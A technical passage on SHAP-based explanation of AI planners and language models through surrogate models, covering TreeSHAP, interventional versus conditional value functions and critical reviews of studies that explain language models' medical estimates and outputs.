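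$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.80 - 0.38) + (0.90 - 0.42)\bigr] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.42 - 0.38) + (0.90 - 0.80)\bigr] = 0.07$$

and they sum to 0.52, the difference between 0.90 and the base value of 0.38.

Repeating the walk down the tree for each coalition would again double the work with every added feature. TreeSHAP instead goes down the tree once and calculates what each leaf contributes to each feature's attribution. This works because the tree's output is a sum over its leaves, so by linearity the attributions can be computed for each leaf separately and then added. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether the walk reaches it. All other features are null players for that leaf and get zero attribution from it.

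For a leaf with output u, the contribution to feature i is

$$W_i\,(o_i - z_i)\,u$$

Here o_i is 1 if the scene's value of feature i leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away, and z_i is the share of training rows at that split that went towards the leaf. The term in parentheses is therefore the change in the share of the walk that continues towards the leaf when feature i goes from absent to present. W_i is the share that continues towards the leaf through the splits on the other features, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights.

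Take the leaf with output 0.90 and the locked door. The other feature on the path is the key. If the key is absent from the coalition, 0.75 of the walk goes towards the leaf, and if it is present, all of it does. Each case has a weight of one half, so W is 0.875. Since o is 1 and z is 0.40, the leaf contributes 0.875 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.4725 to the door. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Leaf | Output | Contribution to L | Contribution to K |
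|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | 0.10 | −0.0600 | 0 |
| Door locked, key out of view | 0.50 | 0.0375 | −0.0875 |
| Door locked, key in view | 0.90 | 0.4725 | 0.1575 |
| Total | | 0.45 | 0.07 |

On a longer path, W covers many coalitions. TreeSHAP doesn't have to list each coalition, because the Shapley weight depends only on the coalition's size. It keeps one running total for each size and updates the totals at every split. At a leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the totals to find W for that feature. If the path splits on the same feature twice, it also removes the earlier entry. Each update takes time proportional to the path's length.

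Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports that running time is proportional to T·L·M·2ᴹ for the brute-force method and to T·L·D² for TreeSHAP. For 100 trees of depth three with eight leaves each, the TreeSHAP expression equals 7,200 regardless of the number of features. The brute-force expression equals about 1.6 million with eight features and 16.8 billion with 20. These figures show how the work grows, not the actual number of operations. The 2018 paper reports that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, over 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

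Speed matters most when the analyst wants to explain every scene in a dataset. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney patient data, and would still leave some random error. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, and they checked its results against the brute-force method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

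### Why one order is not enough

An older shortcut for trees, the *Saabas method*, follows only the path the scene takes through the tree. In the example, the average output is 0.38 at the root, 0.80 after the split on the door and 0.90 after the split on the key, so the door gets 0.42 and the key 0.10. This amounts to adding the features only in the order of the splits.

Lundberg and colleagues show in their 2018 paper how the Saabas method violates consistency. Their first tree gives a patient a risk score of 80 with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise, and splits on fever first. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough, while SHAP gives 30 to each. The second tree adds 10 to the score whenever the patient has a cough, and splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but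 its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The SHAP library still offers the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it puts too much weight on the lower splits.

### Background rows and interventional TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP replaces absent features with values from background data, and TreeSHAP can do the same in its *interventional* version. If the single baseline is an unlocked door with the key out of view, the tree outputs 0.10 for the empty coalition, 0.50 for L alone, 0.10 for K alone and 0.90 for both. The base value is therefore 0.10, and the attributions are ½(0.40 + 0.80) = 0.60 for the door and ½(0 + 0.40) = 0.20 for the key. KernelSHAP gives the same numbers with the same baseline.

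To find these values without listing coalitions, the algorithm sends the scene and the baseline down the tree together. Where both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they would take different branches, it follows both and records which features came from the scene and which from the baseline. A leaf's Shapley weight depends only on the number of features from each. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that this works, which the original publication did not. The main step shows that removing null players leaves the other attributions unchanged, so each leaf can be treated as its own small game.

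With several background rows, the algorithm repeats this for each row and averages the attributions. The running time is proportional to T·L·R, where R is the number of rows. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. In the example, the door's attribution is 0.60 against a row with an unlocked door and no visible key, 0.80 against a row with an unlocked door and a visible key, and 0 against any row with a locked door. If 50 of the 100 training rows are of the first kind, 10 of the second and 40 of the third, the standard deviation of the attribution across rows is 0.32. A random sample of 100 rows from a large dataset with these proportions would give the average a standard error of about 0.03, and 1,000 rows would give about 0.01.

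A single baseline has no such error. With several rows, the mixture of scenes has to suit the comparison the analyst wants to make. If half of the surrogate's training prompts had a locked door but only one in ten doors the robot meets is locked, the training rows poorly represent its ordinary work. Path-dependent TreeSHAP always uses the training counts stored in the tree, so the analyst can't choose a different mixture.

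Suppose a feature has more than two categories, such as whether the prompt puts the key on the table, on the floor or on a hook, and the surrogate represents it as three yes-or-no columns. If SHAP treats the columns as separate features, it will build inputs in which the key is in two places or none. Laberge and Pequignot extend the algorithm so that such a group of columns enters or leaves a coalition as one feature, which the SHAP library did not support when they wrote.

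### Interventional and conditional value functions

The two versions of TreeSHAP use different value functions, and researchers disagree about which is right. An *interventional* value function sets the present features to their values in the scene and draws the absent ones from the background data, regardless of the present ones. A *conditional* value function draws the absent features only from cases in which the present features have the scene's values.

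To calculate both for the example, one has to know how often the key was in view when the door was unlocked. The tree doesn't record this. Suppose it was 10 of the 60 rows, which agrees with the proportions above. The table gives the value of each coalition and the resulting attributions:

| Value function | None | L | K | L and K | Attribution of L | Attribution of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
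| Interventional, one baseline | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Interventional, all 100 rows | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Conditional, all 100 rows | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Path-dependent | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the path-dependent and interventional versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated. Mayer and Wüthrich give this as a main reason why TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP usually differ, and describe TreeSHAP's value function as conditional. In the example, it is only partly conditional. With L present, the path-dependent walk uses the key's frequency among locked doors, as a conditional value function would. With K present, it still weights the door's branches 60 to 40, as the interventional version does, although 30 of the 40 rows with a visible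 key had a locked door. The order of the splits determines which correlations the walk accounts for, so two trees with identical outputs can have different path-dependent attributions.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional version is correct and that the conditional definition in the original SHAP paper is a mistake. Its example is a model whose output is its first input. The second input always equals the first, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional value function gives each an attribution of ¼, even though the model doesn't use the second input. The interventional value function gives ½ to the first and 0 to the second.

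The conditional result does not break the null player property, which concerns the value function. Knowing the second input changes the conditional expectation, so that input is not a null player in that game. Janzing and colleagues reply that people want an explanation of the model, and the model does not depend on the second input. They regard an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. To find the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves everything else as it was, which means drawing the other inputs from their usual distribution. They separate an object's property in the world from the number someone enters into the algorithm, so the argument needs no assumptions about what causes what in the world. In the robot example, the analyst can write in the prompt that the door is locked whether or not it is.

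The main objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. If every scene in the training log with a visible key also has a locked door, the surrogate's output for a scene with a visible key and no locked door is a guess, and an attribution can depend on that guess. Conditional value functions avoid those inputs but are harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how every subset of features depends on the rest. Different ways of estimating this give different attributions.

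Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their means. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was nearly guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean changes them by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. The example still shows why a rejected applicant would prefer the interventional ranking, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use cannot help them.

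Their second case favours the conditional version. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a LASSO regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions found more of the 40 true genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who has little interest in which genes one model happened to keep. However, a different regression that keeps correlated genes together also spread the credit, even with interventional attributions. The analyst can therefore sometimes solve the problem by changing the model instead of the value function.

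A conditional attribution can also reveal indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but that variable still received conditional credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. This might be useful for checking whether a model relies on a sensitive trait through its proxies.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another option for analysts who know how the features cause one another. This method also sets the present features by intervention, but lets the absent ones respond as they would in the world. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the results equal the interventional ones. If locking a door causes someone to leave the key beside it, locking the door also gets credit for its effect through the key. These values would explain how locking real doors changes the plan, whereas the interventional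 ones explain how the sentence about the lock changes it.

An analyst who wants to know which facts in a prompt drive the surrogate's output should use the interventional version. The conditional version suits someone who sees only part of the scene and wants to know which facts help predict the plan. The choice matters much less if the analyst trained the surrogate on designed prompts with independently chosen features and uses those prompts as background data. The features are then uncorrelated, so the interventional, conditional and path-dependent attributions agree, apart from sampling noise. Designed prompts also cover the unusual combinations of features that interventional SHAP has to evaluate.

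An analyst may not notice which form of TreeSHAP the software's settings have selected. Since version 0.47, the SHAP library has used interventional TreeSHAP if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. The shapiq library uses the path-dependent form by default. For the same tree and scene, the key's attribution could therefore be 0.14 in one library and 0.07 in the other.

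### Separating interactions

Lundberg and colleagues extended TreeSHAP to calculate *SHAP interaction values*, which separate a feature's own effect from what it adds in combination with each other feature. With two features, the interaction is

$$v(L,K) - v(L) - v(K) + v(\text{none})$$

With the single baseline, the interaction between the door and the key is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40, and each feature gets half. Of the door's 0.60, 0.40 is its own effect and 0.20 comes from the interaction. The key's entire 0.20 comes from the interaction, because in this tree a visible key makes no difference unless the door is locked. Computing interactions takes about M times as long as ordinary TreeSHAP.

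### One attribution vector for each subgoal

A surrogate that predicts several subgoals has several outputs, and SHAP explains each of them separately. Suppose the example tree's leaves also give probabilities for "unlock the door" and for everything else:

| Leaf | Fetch the key | Unlock the door | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Door locked, key out of view | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
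| Door locked, key in view | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the single baseline, the attributions for the scene with a locked door and a visible key are:

| Feature | Fetch the key | Unlock the door | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Key in view | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |

Each column sums to the change in that subgoal's probability. Each row sums to zero, so a feature can make one subgoal more likely only by making others less likely, which a single column doesn't show. The locked door lowers the probability of "other" and raises that of both remaining subgoals, while the visible key lowers the probability of both "other" and "unlock the door" and raises that of the third.

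To explain why the surrogate favours one subgoal over another, the analyst can subtract the second subgoal's column from the first's. For fetching the key over unlocking the door, the locked door contributes 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and the visible key contributes 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. These contributions are much closer to each other than the 0.60 and 0.20 that the same two facts contribute to the probability of fetching the key.

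### Probabilities and log-odds

The rows sum to zero only if SHAP explains probabilities. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs on another scale, then convert the total to a probability. With two classes, that scale is *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the SHAP library explains by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. For a scikit-learn random forest, the attributions are in probability units.

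If a boosted surrogate gave the same probabilities of fetching the key as the example tree, its log-odds would be −2.20 at 0.10, 0 at 0.50 and 2.20 at 0.90. With the single baseline, the door's attribution is 3.30 and the key's is 1.10. Adding both to the base value of −2.20 gives 2.20, which converts back to a probability of 0.90. Only this total can be meaningfully converted. Converting the door's 3.30 by itself gives 0.96, which is not the door's contribution to the probability.

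Log-odds also give more weight to changes near certainty. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 2.20 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. A fact that makes a likely subgoal almost certain may therefore rank first when attributions are measured in log-odds but low when they are measured in probability.

With several subgoals, a boosted classifier typically calculates one score per subgoal and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

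$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the score of subgoal k. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a visible key raises every score by 1, its attribution is +1 for every subgoal, although it has no effect on the choice. Attributions for scores need not sum to zero across subgoals, and a positive attribution does not show that the subgoal became more likely. Only the differences in attribution between subgoals are informative.

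Probabilities make explanations of a choice among subgoals easier to read. The SHAP library's TreeSHAP can explain probabilities directly, but only in its interventional version. KernelSHAP can explain any number the surrogate returns.

### Which algorithm to use

Interventional TreeSHAP is the natural choice for a tree or an ensemble of trees because it computes exact SHAP values relative to the chosen background rows and is fast enough to explain every scene. The path-dependent version is useful mainly when the analyst has the fitted model but no suitable background data.

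A linear surrogate needs neither KernelSHAP nor TreeSHAP, because a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average. For logistic regression, the same formula gives attributions in log-odds. This convenience is not a reason to prefer a linear surrogate. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a mortality risk that depended only on age and body mass index, and as they made the relationship more non-linear, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features, even when the non-linearity was moderate. SHAP would have correctly attributed part of that model's output to those features, although they had no effect on the simulated risk.

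KernelSHAP is for surrogates that aren't tree models, such as a small neural network. With eight features, the analyst can evaluate all 256 coalitions and avoid sampling error. With more features, they should use paired sampling, check the standard errors and switch off automatic feature selection. Mayer and Wüthrich prefer a related method, PermutationSHAP, which adds the features in random orders and runs each order forwards and backwards. If features interact at most in pairs, a single order run both ways gives exact values.

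KernelSHAP is also convenient for comparing surrogates of different types. If the analyst explains a tree ensemble with path-dependent TreeSHAP and a neural network with KernelSHAP, the attributions may differ only because the two methods use different value functions. Using KernelSHAP on both surrogates, with the same background rows and output scale, removes this source of disagreement. For the tree ensemble, the analyst can instead use interventional TreeSHAP with the same background rows.

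## What studies of surrogates for language models have found

Han and colleagues come closest to the full procedure. They computed SHAP values on a surrogate fitted to language models' answers, but those answers were numbers, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, rather than subgoals. Other researchers have built quite different surrogates for language models, and most compute something other than SHAP values.

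### Twenty risk factors and three language models

Han and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 20,000 prompts, each describing an imaginary patient by 20 established risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and diabetes. They asked for the patient's risk, in per cent, of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. The models, all long since replaced by newer ones, answered every prompt ten times at temperature zero. As a surrogate for each model, the researchers fitted a linear regression to its 200,000 answers.

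The coefficients give the change in estimated risk, in percentage points, when a risk factor rises by one unit. Six of them show the range:

| Risk factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, per year | 0.784 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Diabetes | 14.562 | 8.338 | 4.899 |
| Abnormal blood lipids | 7.294 | 2.919 | 3.161 |
| Current smoker | 5.418 | 6.060 | 2.560 |
| Waist-hip ratio, per unit | 0.426 | 3.948 | −0.313 |
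| Uric acid, per mg/dL | 0.035 | 0.053 | −0.046 |

Han and colleagues highlight the waist-hip ratio. A higher ratio is an established risk factor, yet Claude's coefficient is 9.3 times GPT-4's, and Gemini's is slightly negative. The contrast in estimated risk is smaller, because nobody's waist-hip ratio changes by a whole unit. The middle half of the participants they studied from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, had ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top changes the estimated risk by 0.06 percentage points for GPT-4, 0.51 for Claude and −0.04 for Gemini. The surrogates differ far more on diabetes, which adds almost ten percentage points more in GPT-4's surrogate than in Gemini's.

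The signs of the smallest coefficients are also less certain than the reported confidence intervals make them look. The intervals appear to treat all 200,000 answers as independent, although ten come from each patient, and this makes them too narrow. If the ten answers were always identical, GPT-4's correct interval for the waist-hip ratio would run from −0.49 to 1.34 rather than 0.14 to 0.71, and only Claude's coefficient would clearly differ from zero. Han and colleagues also cite Gemini's negative coefficient for uric acid as contradicting medical knowledge, but with intervals this wide it could be zero.

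### What SHAP adds to a linear surrogate

Han and colleagues print one example prompt, about a 64-year-old woman with abnormal blood lipids, a family history of heart disease and no diabetes. The formula for linear surrogates (coefficient times distance from the background average) gives her SHAP values. The table lists five of them in percentage points, with the UK Biobank participants as the background and medians in place of averages for age and waist-hip ratio:

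| Fact about the patient | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 64 | +5.5 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Abnormal blood lipids (13% of participants) | +6.4 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Female (55% of participants) | −2.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| No diabetes (95% of participants) | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Waist-hip ratio 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.01 |

These figures are easier to read than the coefficients because they are all in the same unit and refer to one person. But anyone with the coefficients and the background averages could calculate them by hand, so SHAP adds no information about the language model. The surrogate has no interaction terms, so abnormal lipids contribute 6.4 points for every patient who has them, whether aged 40 or 69. If GPT-4 gives lipids more weight in older patients, these SHAP values cannot show it.

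The direct Shapley methods discussed earlier can produce a breakdown for individual patients from the language model itself, though they need much more computation. Han and colleagues, however, say that such a breakdown cannot be obtained from the language model. Their surrogate took a median of 0.84 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 seconds for the language models, which gives the 900- to 2,100-fold speed-up mentioned earlier.

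The coefficients also depend on what else the prompt mentions. Han and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with shorter lists of risk factors. Being male added 6.2 points to the estimated risk with the full list, and 13.5 with only the inputs of a standard American risk calculator. The effect of current smoking rose from 5.4 to 9.0 points, and that of diabetes fell from 14.6 to 10.8. The risk factors were independent of one another, so dropping some from the regression would hardly have changed the coefficients of the rest. The change must therefore come from GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 seems to rely more on sex and smoking when the prompt gives less information about the patient, so an attribution from one prompt format may not apply to another.

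### How closely the surrogates match the language models

In Han and colleagues' study, the surrogates' R-squared against the language models' answers ranged from 0.683 to 0.876 for heart disease, 0.801 to 0.876 for stroke risk, 0.840 to 0.957 for kidney function and 0.721 to 0.979 for lung function. All these figures come from the data used to fit the regressions, with no separate test set. That matters little here, because a regression with about 20 coefficients can hardly overfit 20,000 patients.

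The variation that the surrogates leave unexplained is more important, and it reaches almost a third for heart disease. It probably comes both from randomness in the answers and from patterns that a linear model cannot represent. For one example patient, three answers about stroke risk were 14.1, 8.2 and 5.2 per cent, even though the temperature was zero. Han and colleagues could use their ten answers per patient to estimate the highest R-squared that any surrogate could reach, but they do not report an estimate. They have published their prompts and answers, so other researchers could estimate this maximum and check whether boosted trees come closer to it than linear models do.

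The misfit shows in the example of the 64-year-old woman, which lists three answers, all 9.5 per cent, without saying which language model gave them. The published coefficients give her an estimated risk of 19.9 per cent in GPT-4's surrogate, 16.2 in Claude's and 11.9 in Gemini's. Whichever model answered, its surrogate's estimate is too high, and GPT-4's would be more than double the answer. One patient is weak evidence about average fidelity, but SHAP explains one patient at a time, so her SHAP values would account for a risk that the language model did not report.

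The linear surrogates can also produce negative risk estimates for low-risk patients. For a 40-year-old woman with the same measurements, normal lipids and no family history, the estimated risk would be −9.1 per cent in GPT-4's surrogate, −4.4 per cent in Claude's and −9.4 per cent in Gemini's. Logistic regression would avoid negative estimates.

Han and colleagues also found that the language models' direct estimates of kidney and lung function cluster at certain values, while the surrogates' estimates vary smoothly. They consider this smoothness an advantage because it makes predictions more consistent, but it also makes the surrogate less faithful to the language model it is used to explain. If a language model gives many similar patients the same estimate, a small change in creatinine often has no effect on that estimate, but it always changes the surrogate's.

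### A test against real patients

Han and colleagues' main evidence that the surrogates are worth interpreting comes from using the heart disease surrogates to rank 357,113 UK Biobank participants by risk. Over ten years, 22,866 of them had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The measure was the *C-index*, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the person who fell ill first had the higher predicted risk. The surrogates scored 0.736 for GPT-4, 0.740 for Claude and 0.732 for Gemini, slightly above two standard risk calculators, which scored 0.727 and 0.720. Han and colleagues argue that poor predictions would have meant the surrogates had failed as approximations.

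However, this test compares the surrogates with patients' later health, not with the language models' answers. The three surrogates weight diabetes very differently, yet their scores are within 0.008 of each other. A test that barely distinguishes GPT-4's surrogate from Gemini's cannot show that either resembles its own language model. The C-index also stayed the same when Han and colleagues varied GPT-4's temperature. The average predicted risk rose from 13.7 per cent at temperature zero to 15.1 per cent at temperature one, while the C-index was 0.736 throughout. The UK Biobank results support using the surrogates to predict disease, but the R-squared values are more relevant evidence of fidelity.

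### Race in estimates of kidney and lung function

The most convincing result concerns race. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Its 2021 successor omits this adjustment because race is not a biological category. Han and colleagues asked the same three language models to make this estimate for 20,000 imaginary patients, half described as Black and half as White, and fitted an equation of the same form to the answers.

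The fitted factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. If the prompt described a White patient with a kidney function estimate of 50 as Black instead, the estimate would rise to about 58 with GPT-4 and 61 with Claude, but would barely change with Gemini. Overestimating kidney function can delay diagnosis and treatment. Han and colleagues did not apply SHAP here.

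This result also depends less on the surrogate's accuracy. Race was independent of the other inputs, as in a randomised experiment, so comparing the average log estimates for Black and White patients would give nearly the same factors without a regression. Each model gave one answer per patient, which avoids the problem of repeated answers in the confidence intervals. GPT-4's interval is narrow, from 1.149 to 1.158.

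A single coefficient in a surrogate can hide how an effect differs between groups. Han and colleagues fitted separate regressions for men and women to language models' estimates of lung function, measured as the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. GPT-4's estimates were 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men, and 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for White women. For Claude, the differences were 0.438 and 0.357 litres. A surrogate with one race coefficient for both sexes would have estimated GPT-4's reduction at about 0.09 litres, which is far too large for men and too small for women.

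### Smaller language models as surrogates

A surrogate can be a language model instead of a regression or a tree. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a small, cheap language model, called a *proxy*, to explain a large, expensive one. They run KernelSHAP or LIME on the proxy and use the resulting explanations for the large model. The proxy doesn't need training on the large model's answers. It accepts any prompt, so the analyst doesn't have to define a fixed set of features shared by all prompts.

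Liu and colleagues use small models as surrogates to reduce the cost of explaining large ones. They use 1,000 altered copies of a prompt for each explanation, so explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts takes 50,000 calls and costs more than 100 dollars. Small models, such as those in the Qwen 2.5 series with up to seven billion parameters, run on an ordinary graphics card. The approach relies on earlier findings that different language models often behave alike, and it includes two checks for cases where they don't.

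The first check covers a whole task. On a sample of at most 50 inputs, it compares how well the two models' explanations predict the large model's answers to altered prompts. If q stands for that accuracy, the difference for input i is

$$d_i = q_i^{\text{proxy}} - 0.9\,q_i^{\text{large}}$$

The proxy passes the first check if a statistical test shows that its explanations are, on average, at least 90 per cent as accurate as the large model's own. The second check applies to every new prompt and requires both models to give the same answer. If their answers differ, the analyst explains the large model directly, without the savings from using the proxy.

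Liu and colleagues tested 12 language models on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions. Explanations from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts almost as well as GPT-4o's own explanations. With LIME, Qwen's and GPT-4o's explanations had accuracies of 89.6 and 91.7 per cent for sentiment, 80.8 and 88.0 for multiple choice, and 89.4 and 97.7 for factual questions. The reported fidelity of over 90 per cent is the ratio of Qwen's accuracy to GPT-4o's, which ranged from 92 to 98 per cent, not the share of attributions that were correct.

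High accuracy can be easy to reach on this measure. If, hypothetically, 85 per cent of the altered copies of a review kept GPT-4o's original verdict, an explanation that ignored every word and always predicted that verdict would score 85 per cent. GPT-4o's own explanations would beat this baseline by 6.7 points in sentiment analysis and the proxy's would beat it by 4.6, about two thirds as much. Without the real percentage, one cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from the attributions.

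Proxy explanations for GPT-4o cost 9.5 per cent as much as direct ones on average. This figure matches the published ratios if the small models run on the analyst's own hardware and are counted as free. With paid access to the small models, the best proxies still saved about 87 per cent. Savings were smallest for multiple-choice questions, where explanations from free proxies still cost about 18 per cent as much as direct ones. Much of that cost presumably comes from questions on which the models disagreed and the analyst had to use GPT-4o.

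A proxy can match the original model's output on one prompt for different reasons. Suppose a smaller planner for the robot starts with "fetch the key" with probability 0.70 when the door is locked and 0.10 when it isn't, regardless of the other facts. In the full scene it behaves exactly like the original planner, so the scene passes the second check. But its Shapley values are 0.60 for the locked door and zero for the other two facts, while the original planner's are 0.467, 0.217 and −0.083. The check on the whole task may catch such a proxy, but it only tests the average over many inputs.

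Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing GPT-4o's prompts according to the proxy's attributions. They added harmful worked examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80 per cent, and then removed every example with a negative attribution:

| Benchmark | Random deletion | Proxy's attributions | GPT-4o's own attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
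| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

The proxy's attributions were nearly as useful as GPT-4o's own in a comparison that depends on GPT-4o's actual behaviour. However, a misleading example probably harms most language models, so it may be easier to identify with a proxy than a subtle influence on a plan. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the least important worked examples while keeping at least 90 per cent of GPT-4o's performance. On mathematical word problems, they could drop 35.5 per cent of the examples using the proxy's attributions, 37.2 per cent using GPT-4o's own and 25.3 per cent by deleting at random. On school chemistry questions the gap was larger, with 41.0 per cent for the proxy and 49.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

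### Which sentence led to which

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate which sentences of a prompt led to a given sentence of the reply. They use SHAP only for comparison, in the form of GradientSHAP. Their method suits free text because it treats each sentence as a feature and so doesn't need fields such as "door locked".

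The surrogate is an *energy-based model*, which gives every pair of prompt x and reply y a number called its energy, E(x, y). Low energy means that the two fit together. The network learns by comparing a real pair with mismatched ones. For a real pair (x, y) and a set of mismatched pairs (x′, y′), it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how sharply the network distinguishes between energies. Suppose the prompt "the door is locked" has an energy of 1 with its real reply, "fetch the key", and 3 with a reply taken from another prompt. With τ = 1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Lowering the real pair's energy or raising the other's brings the loss closer to zero.

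A second network then selects the prompt sentences that best explain a chosen sentence of the reply. Training rewards it when the selected sentences have low energy with the chosen sentence and the rest have high energy, and penalises it for selecting too many. Training takes 20,000 calls to the language model, and the trained network needs no more. LIME, adapted to whole sentences, takes 1,000 calls per prompt, so the network uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts.

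The surrogate's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of mismatched pairs. Rezaee and colleagues trained one version only to tell the target model's replies from those of people and other language models. They then tested it on 500 sentences, each with its real source and a distractor on the same topic. It chose the real source in 57.2 per cent of cases, hardly better than chance. A version trained only on mismatched fragments of prompts and replies reached 84.2 per cent, and a combination of both reached 95.4 per cent. A surrogate can evidently learn what a language model's replies look like without learning which parts of the prompt they depend on.

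To test the attributions on the language models themselves, Rezaee and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model again with only the selected facts, and once more with those facts removed. A separate model judged how strongly the new text implied the original sentence. The difference between the two scores is the *faithfulness gap*, and a larger gap is better. They also calculated the gap from the similarity of the sentences' embeddings:

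| Method of selecting facts | Llama, implication | Gemma, implication | Llama, similarity | Gemma, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME, 1,000 calls per prompt | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

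The surrogate clearly beats random selection, but LIME beats it on all four measures. Matching words between the facts and the biography also works much better than the surrogate on the similarity measure. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to verbatim overlap and regard implication as the more meaningful test. They also report that the surrogate outperforms the models' own explanations. This holds for Llama, but Gemma identified its sources better than the surrogate did on the implication measure. GradientSHAP had a gap of 0.160 for Gemma, below the surrogate's 0.228.

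All the gaps based on implication are modest in absolute terms. Llama's text still scored 0.512 without the facts the surrogate selected, compared with 0.620 with only those facts. Language models can write a plausible biography partly from memory, so removing a fact from the prompt does not always remove it from the reply. This is less of a problem for a robot's scene, because the planner could not have learned from training text whether a particular door is locked.

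For the more open task of answering people's questions, Rezaee and colleagues measured only whether the selections agreed with those of other language models. In one example, someone asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and wants the answer explained as if to a five-year-old. For a sentence in the reply, the surrogate gives 0.82 of the weight to the request for a simple explanation, while GPT-4o gives it none and puts 0.70 on the question. Either could be right, since a request for simplicity may well determine how a sentence turns out, and agreement with another language model cannot show which one is.

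### Regression on the model's stated reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) fit a local linear surrogate whose inputs are the language model's own reasons. They ask the model to classify a text, give a probability and list the factors behind its judgement with a weight for each. They then change the weights slightly, send the same factors back with the new weights and record the new probability. After many repetitions, they use linear regression to estimate how much the probability changes with each weight. They use the regression coefficients as explanations and compute no SHAP values.

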